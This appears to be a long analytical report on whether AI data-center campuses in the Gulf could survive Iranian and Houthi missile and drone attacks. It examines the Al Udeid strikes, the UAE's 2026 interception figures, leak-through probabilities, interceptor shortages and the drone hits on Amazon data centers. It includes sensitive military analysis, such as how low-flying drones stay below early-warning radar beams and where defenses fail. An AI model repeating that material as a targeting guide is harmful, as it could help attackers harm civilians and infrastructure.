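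Saudi Arabia "appeared helpless" against the barrages of early October, according to AP's *Why Saudi Arabia has struggled to defend itself* (2026), despite a 90% interception rate. Experts in CBS News' *Saudi Arabia spends billions on its military* blamed geography, a shortage of interceptors and changing Houthi tactics. Interceptors were short partly because the Gulf states had used large numbers of them against Iran in the spring. Davison (2026), in *How are Yemen’s Houthis attacking Saudi Arabia so effectively?*, described the attacks as shattering the kingdom's image as a safe place to invest. The UAE had faced the same worry about its image in 2022, after far fewer hits.

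Bombing has not stopped the launches this time either. In mid-November the Houthis reported 75 Saudi air and missile strikes in 24 hours but still claimed new missile attacks on Riyadh, according to Xinhua's *Houthis claim fresh strikes on Saudi Arabia amid battlefield gains in Yemen* (2026). They were also gaining ground, and Yemeni government forces had just withdrawn from positions overlooking the Bab al-Mandab Strait, the southern entrance to the Red Sea.

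### Have they threatened data centers?

No Houthi threat against a Gulf data center is publicly known, but Iran has threatened Stargate UAE by name. The nearest precedent is from December 2023, when a Telegram channel linked to the Houthis published a map of the undersea cables that run through the Red Sea. The Houthis later denied any plan to attack them. Three cables broke in February 2024, probably because a ship that the Houthis had hit dragged its anchor as it drifted.

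The lack of a threat is only mildly reassuring, because the Houthis keep adding targets and could easily add a data center. In October they called workers at Saudi airports and oil facilities legitimate targets, and one official warned the United States of a "painful response" if it entered the war, according to The Straits Times' *Houthi official warns of ‘swift, painful response’ if US enters Yemen war* (2026). They could deliver that response by attacking a campus full of American chips. In November Saree insisted that the group attacked only oil and military sites, but the same day he claimed a strike on a financial center in Riyadh. Most recently, he warned people to evacuate Aramco's headquarters and the Al Faisaliah Tower, a Riyadh skyscraper with offices and a hotel, according to CNA's *Yemen's Houthis threaten skyscraper, Aramco site in Saudi capital* (2026).

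### What a second launch area adds

The Houthis add to the Iranian threat mainly by being a second decision-maker. They get weapons, parts and advice from Iran, but they have their own reasons to fight and make their own deals. In May 2025 Oman brokered an agreement under which they stopped attacking American ships, but they kept firing at Israel. On 30 November 2026 they announced a seven-point ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia, again through Oman, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*. Riyadh had not yet replied. A regional source had said in October that the Saudis would accept no truce until the Yemeni government regained the territory it had just lost, according to Naharnet's *Saudi Arabia says no Houthi truce until Yemen govt regains territory* (2026). None of these terms depends on the talks between Iran and the United States.

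The Houthis paused their fire at Israel when Iran's ceasefire began in April 2026, so a lasting deal with Iran would probably calm them too. But a campus needs both truces to hold, the one with Iran and the one with the Houthis. If each had a 90% chance of lasting a year and the two were independent, the chance that both lasted would be 81%. If one truce holding made the other more likely to hold, that figure would be higher, but never above 90%.

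For the UAE, the Houthi truce currently depends on little more than the Houthis having other priorities. The Emirati government has publicly sided with Riyadh, most recently in *UAE strongly condemns Houthi group’s targeting of Riyadh in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a 4 December report by the state news agency WAM. This support falls far short of joining the war, but the UAE's support for one side in Yemen led the Houthis to fire missiles at Abu Dhabi in 2022.

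A second launch area also makes Abu Dhabi harder to defend. The nearest part of the Iranian coast is slightly east of north from the city, and Saada is to the south-west, about 140 degrees away from that direction. The standard Patriot and THAAD radars cover about 120 degrees at most, so a single radar can't cover both directions at once. On the most efficient arc, a missile from Saada gives more warning than one from the Iranian coast, but it is harder to hit because it arrives at about 3.7 km per second instead of 1.5.

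The supply of interceptors is the other constraint. If each of the 278 attacks on Saudi Arabia had been a single ballistic missile and crews had fired two Patriot interceptors at each, they would have used 556, almost all of Lockheed Martin's production for 2025. The real number is probably much lower, because aircraft and guns can shoot down drones. Still, every interceptor assigned to defend against attacks from Yemen is unavailable against Iran, and the Gulf states are all trying to buy from the same few factories.

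The Houthis could not match the volume of Iranian fire, and only their longest-range weapons can reach Abu Dhabi. They are more likely to delay work on a campus than to destroy the campus. At one or two attacks a day, the rate Saudi Arabia has faced since July, repair crews would repeatedly have to take shelter, and foreign contractors might refuse to come.

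## Al Udeid, June 2025: an Iranian salvo that was announced in advance

On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, its first open attack on a Gulf state. Iran had denied any part in the attack on Abqaiq, and it was the Houthis who fired at Abu Dhabi in 2022. Al Udeid is about 30 km from Doha and was then the largest US base in the Middle East, with around 10,000 people and the forward headquarters of US Central Command.

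Iran was retaliating for American strikes on three of its nuclear sites the day before. It gave notice of the attack, fired a modest number of missiles and soon afterwards agreed to a ceasefire with Israel. The defenders stopped all but one missile. Until the 2026 war, the attack was the best public evidence of how Gulf air defenses would perform against Iran itself.

### Fourteen missiles or nineteen

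The American and Qatari counts differ. Trump said Iran fired 14 missiles, and that the defenses shot down 13 and "set free" one because it was heading somewhere harmless. Qatar counted 19. According to Binnie's *Qatari, US air defences defeat Iranian ballistic missile attack*, the Qatari general Shayeq al-Hajri said the defenders shot down the first seven before they reached Qatari territory. Another 12 followed immediately. The defenders stopped 11 of them, and one landed on the base. Central Command gave no figures. CNN (2025) reported on the day that Iranian state television claimed six hits, but later satellite images show damage in only one spot.

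Both counts have one missile getting through, so they differ only on how many the defenders stopped. Trump's 14 matches the number of bunker-busting bombs that US aircraft had just dropped on Iran. Trump also said that Iran had announced that number beforehand, according to *Misiles Patriot de EE.UU. para defender la base aérea de Al Udeid*, an American article reposted by UNDEF, an Argentine defense university. He may have been repeating Iran's number rather than a radar count. The Qatari figure is broken down by wave, so it looks more like a real tally. But 19 could be slightly too high, because radars can mistake spent boosters and debris for missiles.

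The leak-through rate was therefore about 5% or 7%, but the sample is too small for either figure to be a safe guide to a longer war. If every missile had the same independent chance of getting through, one leak in 19 would be consistent with a true rate from well under 1% to 26%.

### The missing dome

Central Command said that evening that Patriot batteries had "defeated" the attack. Three days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, mentioned "reports of something getting through". The Pentagon did not confirm a hit until 11 July, hours after the Associated Press published satellite images of the damage.

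Gambrell (2025), in *Pentagon acknowledges Iran's attack on Qatar air base hit dome*, compared images of the base from the morning of the attack with images from 25 June. A dome visible in the first set was missing from the second, which showed burn marks and some damage to a nearby building. The dome had covered a satellite dish, part of a $15 million terminal for secure voice, video and data links. An Iranian cleric boasted that the base's communications were "completely cut". The Pentagon said the base remained fully operational, which is more plausible because a headquarters of that size would have other links.

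Nobody outside Iran knows whether the dome was the target. A missile aimed at something else on the base could have hit it by chance.

Trump's claim that a missile was "set free" is also hard to reconcile with the damage. Patriot crews sometimes let a missile fall on worthless ground to save interceptors. If they did so here, they misjudged either where it would land or what stood there. They may instead have tried to intercept it and missed. Crews defending an AI campus would have fewer chances to let a missile fall, because buildings, substations and cooling equipment cover much of the ground.

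### A defense with almost every advantage

Trump thanked Iran for "early notice", but accounts differ on who told whom. In *How Qatar defused Iran’s attack on the largest US-run base*, Salem reports that Qatar's foreign ministry spokesperson, Majed al-Ansari, called the attack a complete surprise and said his government had received intelligence from Washington but no direct warning from Iran. Deccan Herald reported that General al-Hajri said Qatar had known in advance, and another Qatari official told Salem it was clear an hour before the attack that Al Udeid was the target. The attack may have surprised Qatar more politically than militarily.

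An hour is a long time in missile defense, since a ballistic missile can cover the roughly 300 km from the nearest stretch of Iranian coast to Al Udeid in about four minutes.

Before the attack, the Americans moved most of the aircraft away and nearly everyone off the base, leaving two Patriot batteries and about 44 US soldiers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June*. They also brought in extra Patriots from Japan and South Korea. Qatar deployed 300 personnel and had its own Patriots at two sites. The evacuation is part of the reason there were no casualties.

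The salvo was also easier to defend against because it consisted entirely of ballistic missiles, the threat that Patriot handles best, with no drones or cruise missiles flying in below them. Abqaiq's defenders had faced only drones and cruise missiles, and had no warning.

Even this small attack used up a lot of interceptors. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid* reported that Caine believed it was the largest Patriot engagement in US history, though he declined to say how many interceptors the crews fired. David Shank, a former head of the US Army's air defense school, estimated two to four per incoming missile. For 19 missiles, that would be 38 to 76 interceptors, worth roughly $150 million to $300 million at the price of the newest type. Seventy-six interceptors would be about an eighth of what Lockheed Martin built in 2025.

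### Reassurance or warning

Many observers found the result reassuring. SOFREP, a military news site, credited the United States with "near-perfect accuracy" in defending its positions. Stratfor's *With a Telegraphed Attack on a U.S. Base in Qatar* (2025) interpreted the limited response as a way out of the crisis, which the ceasefire soon confirmed. Iran also tried to reassure Qatar. Its president phoned the emir to express regret, according to Semafor, and its security council said the strike posed no danger to the Qatari people. On this reading, Gulf defenses worked, and Iran had too much to lose to seriously harm its neighbors.

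A commentary reposted in Globeistan's *Many upshots of Iran’s strike on US forces in Qatar* called the attack a calculated warning that an American military presence no longer protected the Gulf states. SOFREP itself called the exchange "military theater". If so, Iran was not trying to beat the defenses, and their success is weak evidence of how they would perform against a serious attack. Iran had not sent a large salvo, mixed its weapons or attacked without notice. Even so, one missile in a salvo of at most 19 destroyed an expensive fixed installation.

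The two readings led to very different decisions for a data center investor. Under the first, a well-defended campus looked like a reasonable risk, while under the second the risk was still almost unmeasured. The evidence from June 2025 could not show which reading was right, because it came from a single evening on which neither side wanted a long fight.

### The same base in 2026

Iran tested the defenders much harder on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. *Qatar Sends Identical Message to UN, UNSC Concerning Iranian Attack* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives that day's totals, which can be compared directly with those from the earlier attack.

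| | 23 June 2025, Trump's count | 23 June 2025, Qatar's count | 28 February 2026, Qatar's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 14 | 19 | 83 |
| Stopped | 13 | 18 | 81 |
| Leak-through rate | 7.1% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Drones | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Stopped | – | – | 11 |
| Leak-through rate | – | – | 8.3% |

The defenses held up against more than four times as many ballistic missiles. The share that got through fell from 5.3% to 2.4%, which could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the larger attack overwhelmed the defenses that day. Both missiles that got through reached Al Udeid. Falling debris caused more damage elsewhere, and one piece started a fire at a food warehouse that spread to five warehouses.

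The single drone that got through probably did more harm than either missile. Qatar said the drone targeted an early warning radar. Ynetnews placed the radar at Al-Khor, north of Al Udeid, and reported that the IRGC claimed a missile hit while other assessments pointed to a drone. The radar, an American-built AN/FPS-132, detects ballistic missiles at very long range. Radars of this type search upward from about 3 degrees above the horizon, so a drone approaching the radar at 100 meters would stay beneath the beam until it was within 2 km of it.

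Satellite images showed damage to one of the installation's three radar faces. The other two may still work, depending on the condition of the equipment inside, according to Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar*. Reo, Magdy and Toropin (2026), in *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings*, found significant damage but could not tell whether the radar was destroyed. It appears to have been the only one of its kind in the region. Qatar had bought it in a deal valued at $1.1 billion, more than 20,000 times the price of a one-way attack drone.

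Iran kept firing for weeks, and by 18 March it had launched about 200 missiles and nearly 90 drones at Qatar. At Al Udeid it hit two satellite communications sites, according to a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). Several missiles also struck the Combined Air Operations Center, from which the United States had run its air wars in the region for two decades. The strikes left the center inoperable, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in June in *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran* (2026). The building was bunker-like, but it stood above ground.

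After these hits, the accuracy of Iran's missiles and drones looks less like luck than it did in 2025. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who reviewed the Post's images, saw "no random craters indicating misses". That somewhat overstates the case, because most of the images came from Iranian state-affiliated outlets, which had little reason to publish pictures of misses. However, the Post did verify the damage shown, and missiles and drones can destroy a building that stays in the same place for years even if some of them miss.

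### Where each reading held up

The reassuring reading was right about intercepting ballistic missiles. Patriot crews in Qatar stopped nearly all of them on the first day of a real war, and *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reported similar claims from the UAE.

Iran showed less restraint in 2026. *Qatar successfully intercepts 2 ballistic missiles from Iran* (Jamkhou, 2026) reports that Iran fired five ballistic missiles at Qatar on 18 March and that one struck Ras Laffan, the center of the country's gas industry. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that attacks that day and the next damaged at least two sections of the complex, including a heat transfer tower whose loss disrupted several production lines. Iran attacked Qatar even though Qatar had tried to mediate between Iran and the United States, and it attacked again in July, after the ceasefire collapsed.

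The skeptical reading was more accurate about whether fixed, valuable objects survive, which matters most for a campus. Only a small share of the incoming fire got through, but the defenses did not save the radar or the operations center because Iran already knew where they were and could keep firing.

Interceptor stocks also mattered far more than in 2025. The US military fired at least 1,060 Patriot interceptors between 28 February and 8 April, or 43% of its prewar inventory, according to an estimate cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is about 26 a day, enough to repeat the defense of Al Udeid every one and a half to three days at Shank's rate of two to four interceptors per missile.

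The American bombing campaign continued after the loss of the operations center. Commanders had expected an attack, moved the staff out and directed the war from a second center in South Carolina, which they had been expanding for years. By 2024 each center had 300 to 400 people. The work could move because it depended on people and data links, and because the second center already existed. Duplicating a gigawatt of AI capacity would cost nearly a thousand times as much as the Qatar building, which cost $60 million.

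The Pentagon has not said what it will rebuild. David Deptula, a retired general who once directed the operations center, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that future command sites need to be underground. The US military has been looking for contractors to build a hardened underground center at Al Udeid, according to MiGFlug's *Al Udeid Goes Underground After Iranian Barrages*, a post on an aviation company's blog. MEED's *US military approaches contractors for Qatar airbase project* (2026), which is better sourced, described plans in October for a secure campus at a Qatari air base with its own headquarters, operations and utility buildings.

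Two regional officials told Reo and colleagues that the United States had moved many of its assets out of the Gulf, and one of them said these included air defense systems. In June 2025 Washington was able to fly in Patriots from Japan and South Korea to protect one base from an attack it knew was coming. A data center's owner would be unwise to count on the same protection, particularly in a war when every base in the region also needs interceptors.

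## The UAE in 2026: what air defenses stopped and what got through

The UAE defense ministry counted about 2,800 missiles and drones fired at the country by Iran between 28 February and the ceasefire of 8 April 2026, compared with at most 19 missiles in the attack on Al Udeid in June 2025. For the first 11 days, the ministry also published how many its forces had stopped, so readers can calculate the share that got through in that period. After that it published only totals, which are much larger but harder to interpret.

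### Eleven days of full figures

By 2 March, the third day of the war, the ministry had detected 174 ballistic missiles, 689 drones and eight cruise missiles. According to its statement in Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, the defenders destroyed 161 of the ballistic missiles and the other 13 fell into the sea. They intercepted 645 drones, and the other 44 landed in the country. The ministry said it had destroyed all eight cruise missiles, with "some collateral damage", though some later accounts say they struck the UAE.

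The last full breakdown came on 10 March. *Six fatalities and 122 injuries reported as UAE intercepts missiles and drones* (Ata, 2026) gives totals of 262 ballistic missiles and 1,475 drones. Air defenses had destroyed 241 of the missiles, while 19 had fallen into the sea and two on land. Ninety drones had fallen inside the country.

The share of ballistic missiles that got through depends on whether crews fired at those 19. If crews held their fire because they saw the missiles were heading for open water, only two of 243 got through, or 0.8%. If they fired at all 19 and missed, they failed to stop 21 of 262, or 8%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since crews had good reason to save interceptors. Binnie puts the interception rate on 10 March at 95%, but 241 out of 262 is 92%.

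The drone figures are more informative because more drones got through. Subtracting each published total from the next gives a rate for most days.

| Dates | Drones detected | Not intercepted | Leak-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 2 March | 689 | 44 | 6.4% |
| 3 March | 123 | 13 | 10.6% |
| 4 March | 129 | 8 | 6.2% |
| 5 March | 131 | 6 | 4.6% |
| 6 and 7 March | 233 | 5 | 2.1% |
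| 8 March | 117 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 9 March | 18 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 10 March | 35 | 9 | 25.7% |
| All 11 days | 1,475 | 90 | 6.1% |

The share of drones getting through fell for several days after 3 March, perhaps because crews were getting better at finding them or because allied fighters had arrived. Then on 10 March, nine of 35 drones got through. If each drone had a 6% chance of getting through, the probability of nine or more doing so would be about one in 5,000, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the increase. The ministry did not give a reason for it.

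Not every drone counted as "not intercepted" hit a target. Janes reported that some of the 14 drones that air defenses missed on the first day fell into the sea, while the 21 they missed on 1 March hit civilian targets, killing three foreign workers and injuring 58 people.

Outsiders have little evidence to check these figures against. The ministry had reason to reassure residents and investors, and police reportedly arrested 21 people in Dubai and 45 in Abu Dhabi over footage or posts about the attacks. But the figures add up from day to day, and they include failures the ministry could have left out.

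### From "detected" to "engaged"

Binnie noticed that after 10 March the ministry began to write "engaged" instead of "detected" and stopped saying how many weapons had landed. Arab Times' *UAE Intercepts 6 Ballistic Missiles, 7 Cruise Missiles and 39 Drones* (2026) gives the first "engaged" count, with cumulative totals of 268 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,514 drones through 11 March. These equal the previous day's "detected" totals plus the new day's weapons, so the "engaged" totals still include the 90 drones and two missiles that had landed.

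The word "intercepted" was used loosely from the start. Dawn's *11 ballistic missiles, 123 drones intercepted today, says UAE’s defence ministry* (2026) repeats the ministry's headline figure for 3 March, but the running totals in the same statement show that 123 drones were detected. The defenders intercepted 110, and 13 fell in the country.

People often quote the later totals as a record of success. JNS's *Iran fires ballistic missiles at UAE*, for example, reports that the UAE had intercepted nearly 3,000 missiles and drones by early April. Nobody can calculate a leak-through rate from those totals. If drones after 10 March had got through at the earlier rate of 6.1%, about 48 more would have come down in the country before the ceasefire, but the true number could be well above or below that.

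The totals are still a fair guide to how much Iran fired. The last two columns give the average per day since the previous row.

| Total up to | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Drones | Ballistic missiles per day | Drones per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 174 | 8 | 689 | 58 | 230 |
| 10 March | 262 | 8 | 1,475 | 11 | 98 |
| 31 March | 433 | 19 | 1,977 | 8 | 24 |
| 8 April | 537 | 26 | 2,256 | 13 | 35 |
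| 10 May | 551 | 29 | 2,265 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The 31 March row comes from Janes (2026) and the April row from Nukta's *UAE reports 537 ballistic missiles, 2,256 UAVs engaged since Iranian attacks began*. The May totals come from The National's *UAE intercepts two drones from Iran on Sunday* (2026), as do the casualty figures up to then. Ten civilians, two members of the armed forces and a military contractor had died, and 230 people had been injured. The two service members died in a helicopter crash that the authorities attributed to a malfunction.

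### Attacks after the ceasefire

Iran fired 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones at the UAE on 8 April, the day the ceasefire was announced, then stopped until 4 May. The ministry said it intercepted 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and four drones in the May attack, but an oil facility at Fujairah, on the east coast, caught fire and three people were hurt. Accounts differ on what got through. Washington Examiner's *UAE says it intercepted 15 Iranian missiles in first major ceasefire violation* (2026) inferred from the damage that several missiles had, while the UAE blamed a drone for the fire, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE says missile, drone strikes launched from Iran*.

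On 17 May three drones attacked the Barakah nuclear power plant, which supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity. Air defenses shot down two, and the third hit an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter. The Daily Tribune's *UAE says air defenses intercept six hostile drones over past 48 hours* (2026) reported that the ministry had traced all three to Iraq, where Iran has allied militias, and that another six had followed from the same direction. Three drones are too few to estimate an interception rate. But Barakah must be among the most closely guarded places in the UAE, and the third drone still hit outdoor electrical equipment of a kind that AI campuses also have.

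*UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats* (Pavithran) reports that Emirati air defenses were again engaging missiles and drones by 12 July, after the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. In mid-August the UAE reported that two missiles fired at shipping had fallen into the Gulf, and it suspended all trade with Iran. Iran denied firing them. On 31 August air defenses intercepted one drone over Emirati waters. *United Arab Emirates says it has intercepted an Iranian drone* (Rising, 2026) adds that the ministry rejected an Iranian claim to have targeted Al Minhad Air Base in Dubai the same day.

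### The chance that at least one drone gets through

For the owner of a single site, the chance that at least one drone in an attack gets through is more useful than the national leak-through rate of 6%. If each drone independently has the same probability p of getting through, the chance that at least one of n drones does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

On the 2 March figures, p, the chance that any one drone gets through, is 44/689, or 6.4%. At that rate, at least one drone would get through in about 48% of attacks by ten drones and 96% of attacks by 50. On average, 0.6 drones would get through in the smaller attack and 3.2 in the larger one.

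| Leak-through rate | Observed on | Attack by 10 drones | Attack by 50 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 6 and 7 March | 20% | 66% |
| 6.4% | 28 February to 2 March | 48% | 96% |
| 25.7% | 10 March | 95% | almost 100% |

Even on the defenders' best days, at least one drone in an attack of 50 would more likely than not have got through. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 50, a site would need to let through only about 0.1% of drones on average, about one-sixtieth of the UAE's rate in the first three days.

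For ballistic missiles, the same formula gives a much wider range because of the uncertainty over the 19 that fell into the sea. At least one missile would get through in 8% of ten-missile attacks if each had a 0.8% chance of doing so, and in 57% if each had an 8% chance.

These are rough guides, because both assumptions behind the formula are false. Drones in the same attack face the same radars, crews, weather and jamming, so they tend to fail or succeed together. Suppose 2% of drones get through on nine days out of ten and 46% on the tenth, when a radar is down or the fighters are elsewhere. The average is still 6.4%, but the chance that at least one of ten drones gets through falls from 48% to 26%, because most of the leaks happen on the bad days. On a bad day, about 23 drones from an attack of 50 would get through. When failures cluster like this, attacks hit a site less often but more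 severely than the simple formula predicts.

The leak-through rate may also depend on the size of an attack. Crews can deal with only so many targets at once, so the formula probably underestimates how many drones get through in very large attacks and overestimates it in small ones. The March figures offer little support for this. The rate was lowest on 6 and 7 March, when more than 100 drones arrived each day, and highest on 10 March, when only 35 did. But these are daily national totals, which don't show how many drones reached one place at the same time.

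The 6.4% rate is also an average across air bases, ports, hotels and open coast, and it varies from place to place. A campus with its own guns and short-range missiles should do better than that, but one relying on defenses placed to protect something else might do worse.

The leak rate also depends on what counts as a leak. A jammed drone that crashes in the desert counts as one even though it damages nothing, which makes the rate overstate the danger. But the ministry's figures omit drones that nobody detected and count a drone shot down over a refinery as a success even if the wreckage starts a fire, both of which make the rate understate the danger.

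### What happened to the smelter, the refinery and the gas plant

The most serious damage to an industrial site came at the end of March at Al Taweelah, an aluminum smelter on the coast between Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Iranian missiles and drones struck the surrounding industrial zone, and the smelter's owner, Emirates Global Aluminium, reported significant damage and six people injured. The company shut the smelter down and said restoring production could take up to a year.

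Al Taweelah resembles an AI campus more than an oil plant does, at least in how much electricity it uses. It makes around 1.5 million tonnes of aluminum a year at roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, which requires about 2.4 GW of continuous power, more than twice the planned draw of Stargate UAE. But it is unusually slow to restart. A smelter keeps metal molten in hundreds of electrolytic cells, and if the power fails for more than a few hours, the contents begin to solidify. Workers then have to clear and restart the cells a few at a time. Servers can start again as soon as power returns, so a year's recovery time is probably too pessimistic for a campus whose chips survive, though it could easily be too optimistic for one that loses them.

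In the second week of March, a drone started a fire in the industrial complex at Ruwais, in the far west of Abu Dhabi. ADNOC shut the refinery there, the country's largest, with a capacity of 922,000 barrels a day. The shutdown reduced output far more than direct damage from the fire could have. When there is a fire near volatile fuel, an operator will stop everything until it knows what is damaged, and a data center operator would cut power to a burning building for similar reasons.

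Most of the harm at Habshan, an inland complex that processes much of the country's natural gas, came from successful interceptions. In March its operators closed the plant temporarily after air defenses stopped missiles heading for it. On 3 April debris from another interception killed an Egyptian worker, injured four other people and caused significant damage. Debris injured three more people on 8 April. Gas-fired power stations generate most of the UAE's electricity, so a long closure at Habshan could leave an AI campus short of power even if the campus itself wasn't hit.

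Where debris lands depends on where the interception happens. A missile fired from the nearest Iranian coast comes down at about 1.5 km per second and at an angle of about 45 degrees. If Patriot hits it at a height of 15 km, the wreckage is still 15 km short of the target and moving towards it. Light fragments slow down quickly and drop early. Heavy ones, such as the engine casing or an intact warhead, can cover most of that distance in 15 seconds. THAAD intercepts missiles much higher up, which scatters the pieces over a wider area and gives them more time to slow down.

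The authorities said debris also caused several fires at the Borouge petrochemicals plant on 5 April. The government had a motive to blame damage on debris from interceptions rather than on direct hits, and few outsiders could check. The distinction makes little difference to a plant manager, but if some of the "debris" was really a weapon that got through, the true leak-through rate was higher than 6%.

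Drones did most of the other industrial damage. They set fire to the Shah field in Abu Dhabi and a fuel tank at Dubai's main airport, and they hit the oil storage zone at Fujairah several times. They also struck data centers, affecting cloud customers across the region. Unlike Aramco's crews in 2019, operators in the UAE had to make repairs while attacks continued, and Fujairah came under attack again in May.

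### Interceptors: the cost and the supply

The UAE has not published how many interceptors it owns or has fired, but its known THAAD purchases allow a rough estimate of its limits. If each of its two THAAD batteries started with the standard 48 interceptors, and the United States delivered all 96 that it approved in 2022, the UAE would have had 192. At two per target, that is enough for 96 missiles, fewer than the 137 Iran fired on the first day. Patriot and the UAE's other mid-range systems must therefore have made many of the interceptions.

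If about 7% of the 537 ballistic missiles fell into the sea, as in the first 11 days, and crews fired two interceptors at each of the others, they used roughly 1,000 interceptors in less than six weeks. At $4 million each, the price of Patriot's newest interceptor, these would have cost about $4 billion, probably several times what Iran spent on the missiles.

The cost of stopping drones depends almost entirely on which weapon the defenders use. At $35,000 each, the 2,256 drones that Iran sent before the ceasefire would have cost it about $79 million. Shooting them all down with Patriot interceptors, at one per drone, would have cost $9 billion. Using $30,000 guided rockets fired from fighter aircraft, also at one per drone, would have cost $68 million, slightly less than the drones themselves, but that excludes the considerable cost of flying the aircraft.

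For a campus, the cost of stopping a missile should be compared with the value of what the interceptor protects. A gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion or more, so spending $8 million to stop one missile is a small expense by comparison. These ratios therefore don't show that the defender is bound to lose, though people often cite them to argue that. Supply is a bigger problem than money, because no customer can buy interceptors faster than the factories build them.

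Interceptor supply was tight even for the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that US forces had fired 43% of their Patriot interceptors by 8 April, which would mean they started with about 2,500 and had about 1,400 left. At its 2025 production rate, Lockheed Martin would need a year and nine months to replace those fired, with none left over for the UAE or anyone else. In January 2026, before the war, the company agreed with the Pentagon to raise production from about 600 to 2,000 a year over seven years. A similar agreement covers THAAD interceptors, which it had been building at 96 a year.

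Allies made up some of the shortfall. Besides the British and French fighters and Australia's radar aircraft, the UAE received air-to-air missiles from Australia and help from Egypt and Ukraine. Middle East Eye reported that Israel, which established relations with the UAE only in 2020, sent air defense systems and technicians. Fighters and short-range systems were particularly useful because using them against drones saved Patriot interceptors for ballistic missiles.

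Most of these allies had other places to defend, and Israel was itself under Iranian fire. Their help in 2026 was a political decision, and an investor planning a campus for the 2030s can't assume they would all help again.

### How much Iran has left

Iran's fire at the UAE fell sharply after the opening weekend. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones Launched* (2026), published on 14 March, presented the drop as a sign that US and Israeli strikes had degraded Iran's ability to retaliate. Three days later, Binnie saw no reduction in the ministry's ballistic missile figures since the third day of the war. Over that period, Iran had fired an average of 9.3 a day, with daily totals between four and 17.

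Almost all of the fall in ballistic missile fire came in the first two days, while drone launches kept falling until late March. Bombing probably explains part of the decline, since it destroyed launchers and made crews more cautious. But the first-day volley of 137 missiles may also have been a planned surge of weapons already in position, which Iran never meant to repeat daily. Iran then fired a steady nine a day for weeks, which suggests that it was rationing missiles or that its surviving launchers could fire no more.

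After five weeks of bombing, Iran could still increase its fire on the UAE when it chose to, which counts against the view that it was running out of missiles. It fired 20 ballistic missiles at the UAE on 28 March, according to Janes, and 23 on 4 April, more than on any day Binnie had counted after the opening weekend. In the last eight days before the ceasefire, the daily average was higher than in the rest of March after the first three days.

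No public count of Iran's remaining missiles is reliable. In 2022 the head of US Central Command, Kenneth McKenzie, said Iran had more than 3,000 ballistic missiles of all ranges. Iran fired about 550 at Israel in June 2025 and lost an unknown number to Israeli strikes, then had eight months to rebuild before the next war. In 2026 it fired more than 550 at the UAE and about 200 at Qatar, as well as others at Israel and elsewhere. Outsiders can count launches fairly well, but they can't tell how many missiles the bombing destroyed in tunnels or how many new ones Iran has built since.

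Iran's behavior suggests that it kept a working force. Rising reported that Iranian state television showed missiles being launched at American bases in Jordan on 31 August, and Jordan's military said it had intercepted eight. The November attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait came more than eight months into the war. These attacks were all far smaller than those of March, which could mean that Iran is short of missiles, is saving them, or wants to avoid another full-scale war.

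Drones are probably easier to replace than missiles, because Iran can build Shaheds in ordinary workshops that are hard to find and bomb. Its drone fire may therefore recover sooner than its missile fire, and a larger share of drones than missiles got through the UAE's defenses.

The number of interceptors the defenders need can be estimated without knowing how many missiles Iran has left. Engaging every 100 ballistic missiles would take 200 interceptors, a third of Lockheed Martin's Patriot interceptor output in 2025. At the early April pace of 13 missiles a day, the UAE would need 26 interceptors daily. If all of them were Patriots, the entire 2025 output would last 23 days.

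## The Amazon data centers hit in the UAE and Bahrain, 2026

On 1 and 2 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Another drone struck near a third, in Bahrain, and put it out of action. By early December, Amazon had not announced a return to normal service in either country. These strikes are better evidence of how an AI campus would fare than attacks on refineries or air bases would be, though the buildings were probably far smaller than a campus and served ordinary business customers.

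Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power and storage to other companies. It groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with separate power, cooling and networking, meant to keep working when another zone fails. The Bahrain region opened in 2019 and the UAE region in 2022 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Each had three zones.

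### From one fire to two damaged regions

At about 16:30 UAE time on 1 March, "objects" struck a data center in one UAE zone and started a fire, according to AWS's public status log (AWS, 2026). Within an hour, AWS told customers about a "localized power issue", but it did not mention the objects or the fire until about five hours after the impact.

Firefighters cut power to the building and shut off its backup generators while they put out the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power. Data center operators spend heavily on generators to keep running through a grid failure, but generators don't help when the fire service needs all the power off.

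At first, the region's other two zones kept running. AWS steered traffic away from the damaged zone, and customers who already ran copies of their applications in other zones were largely unaffected. Customers without copies rushed to rent machines in the two remaining zones, and some machine types ran short there.

The next morning, about 17 hours after the first strike, AWS reported errors in one of its Bahrain zones and, three minutes later, in a second UAE zone. That left the UAE region with one working zone out of three. Programs already running there mostly kept working, but customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region. The main storage and database services were failing, and so was the website customers use to manage their systems.

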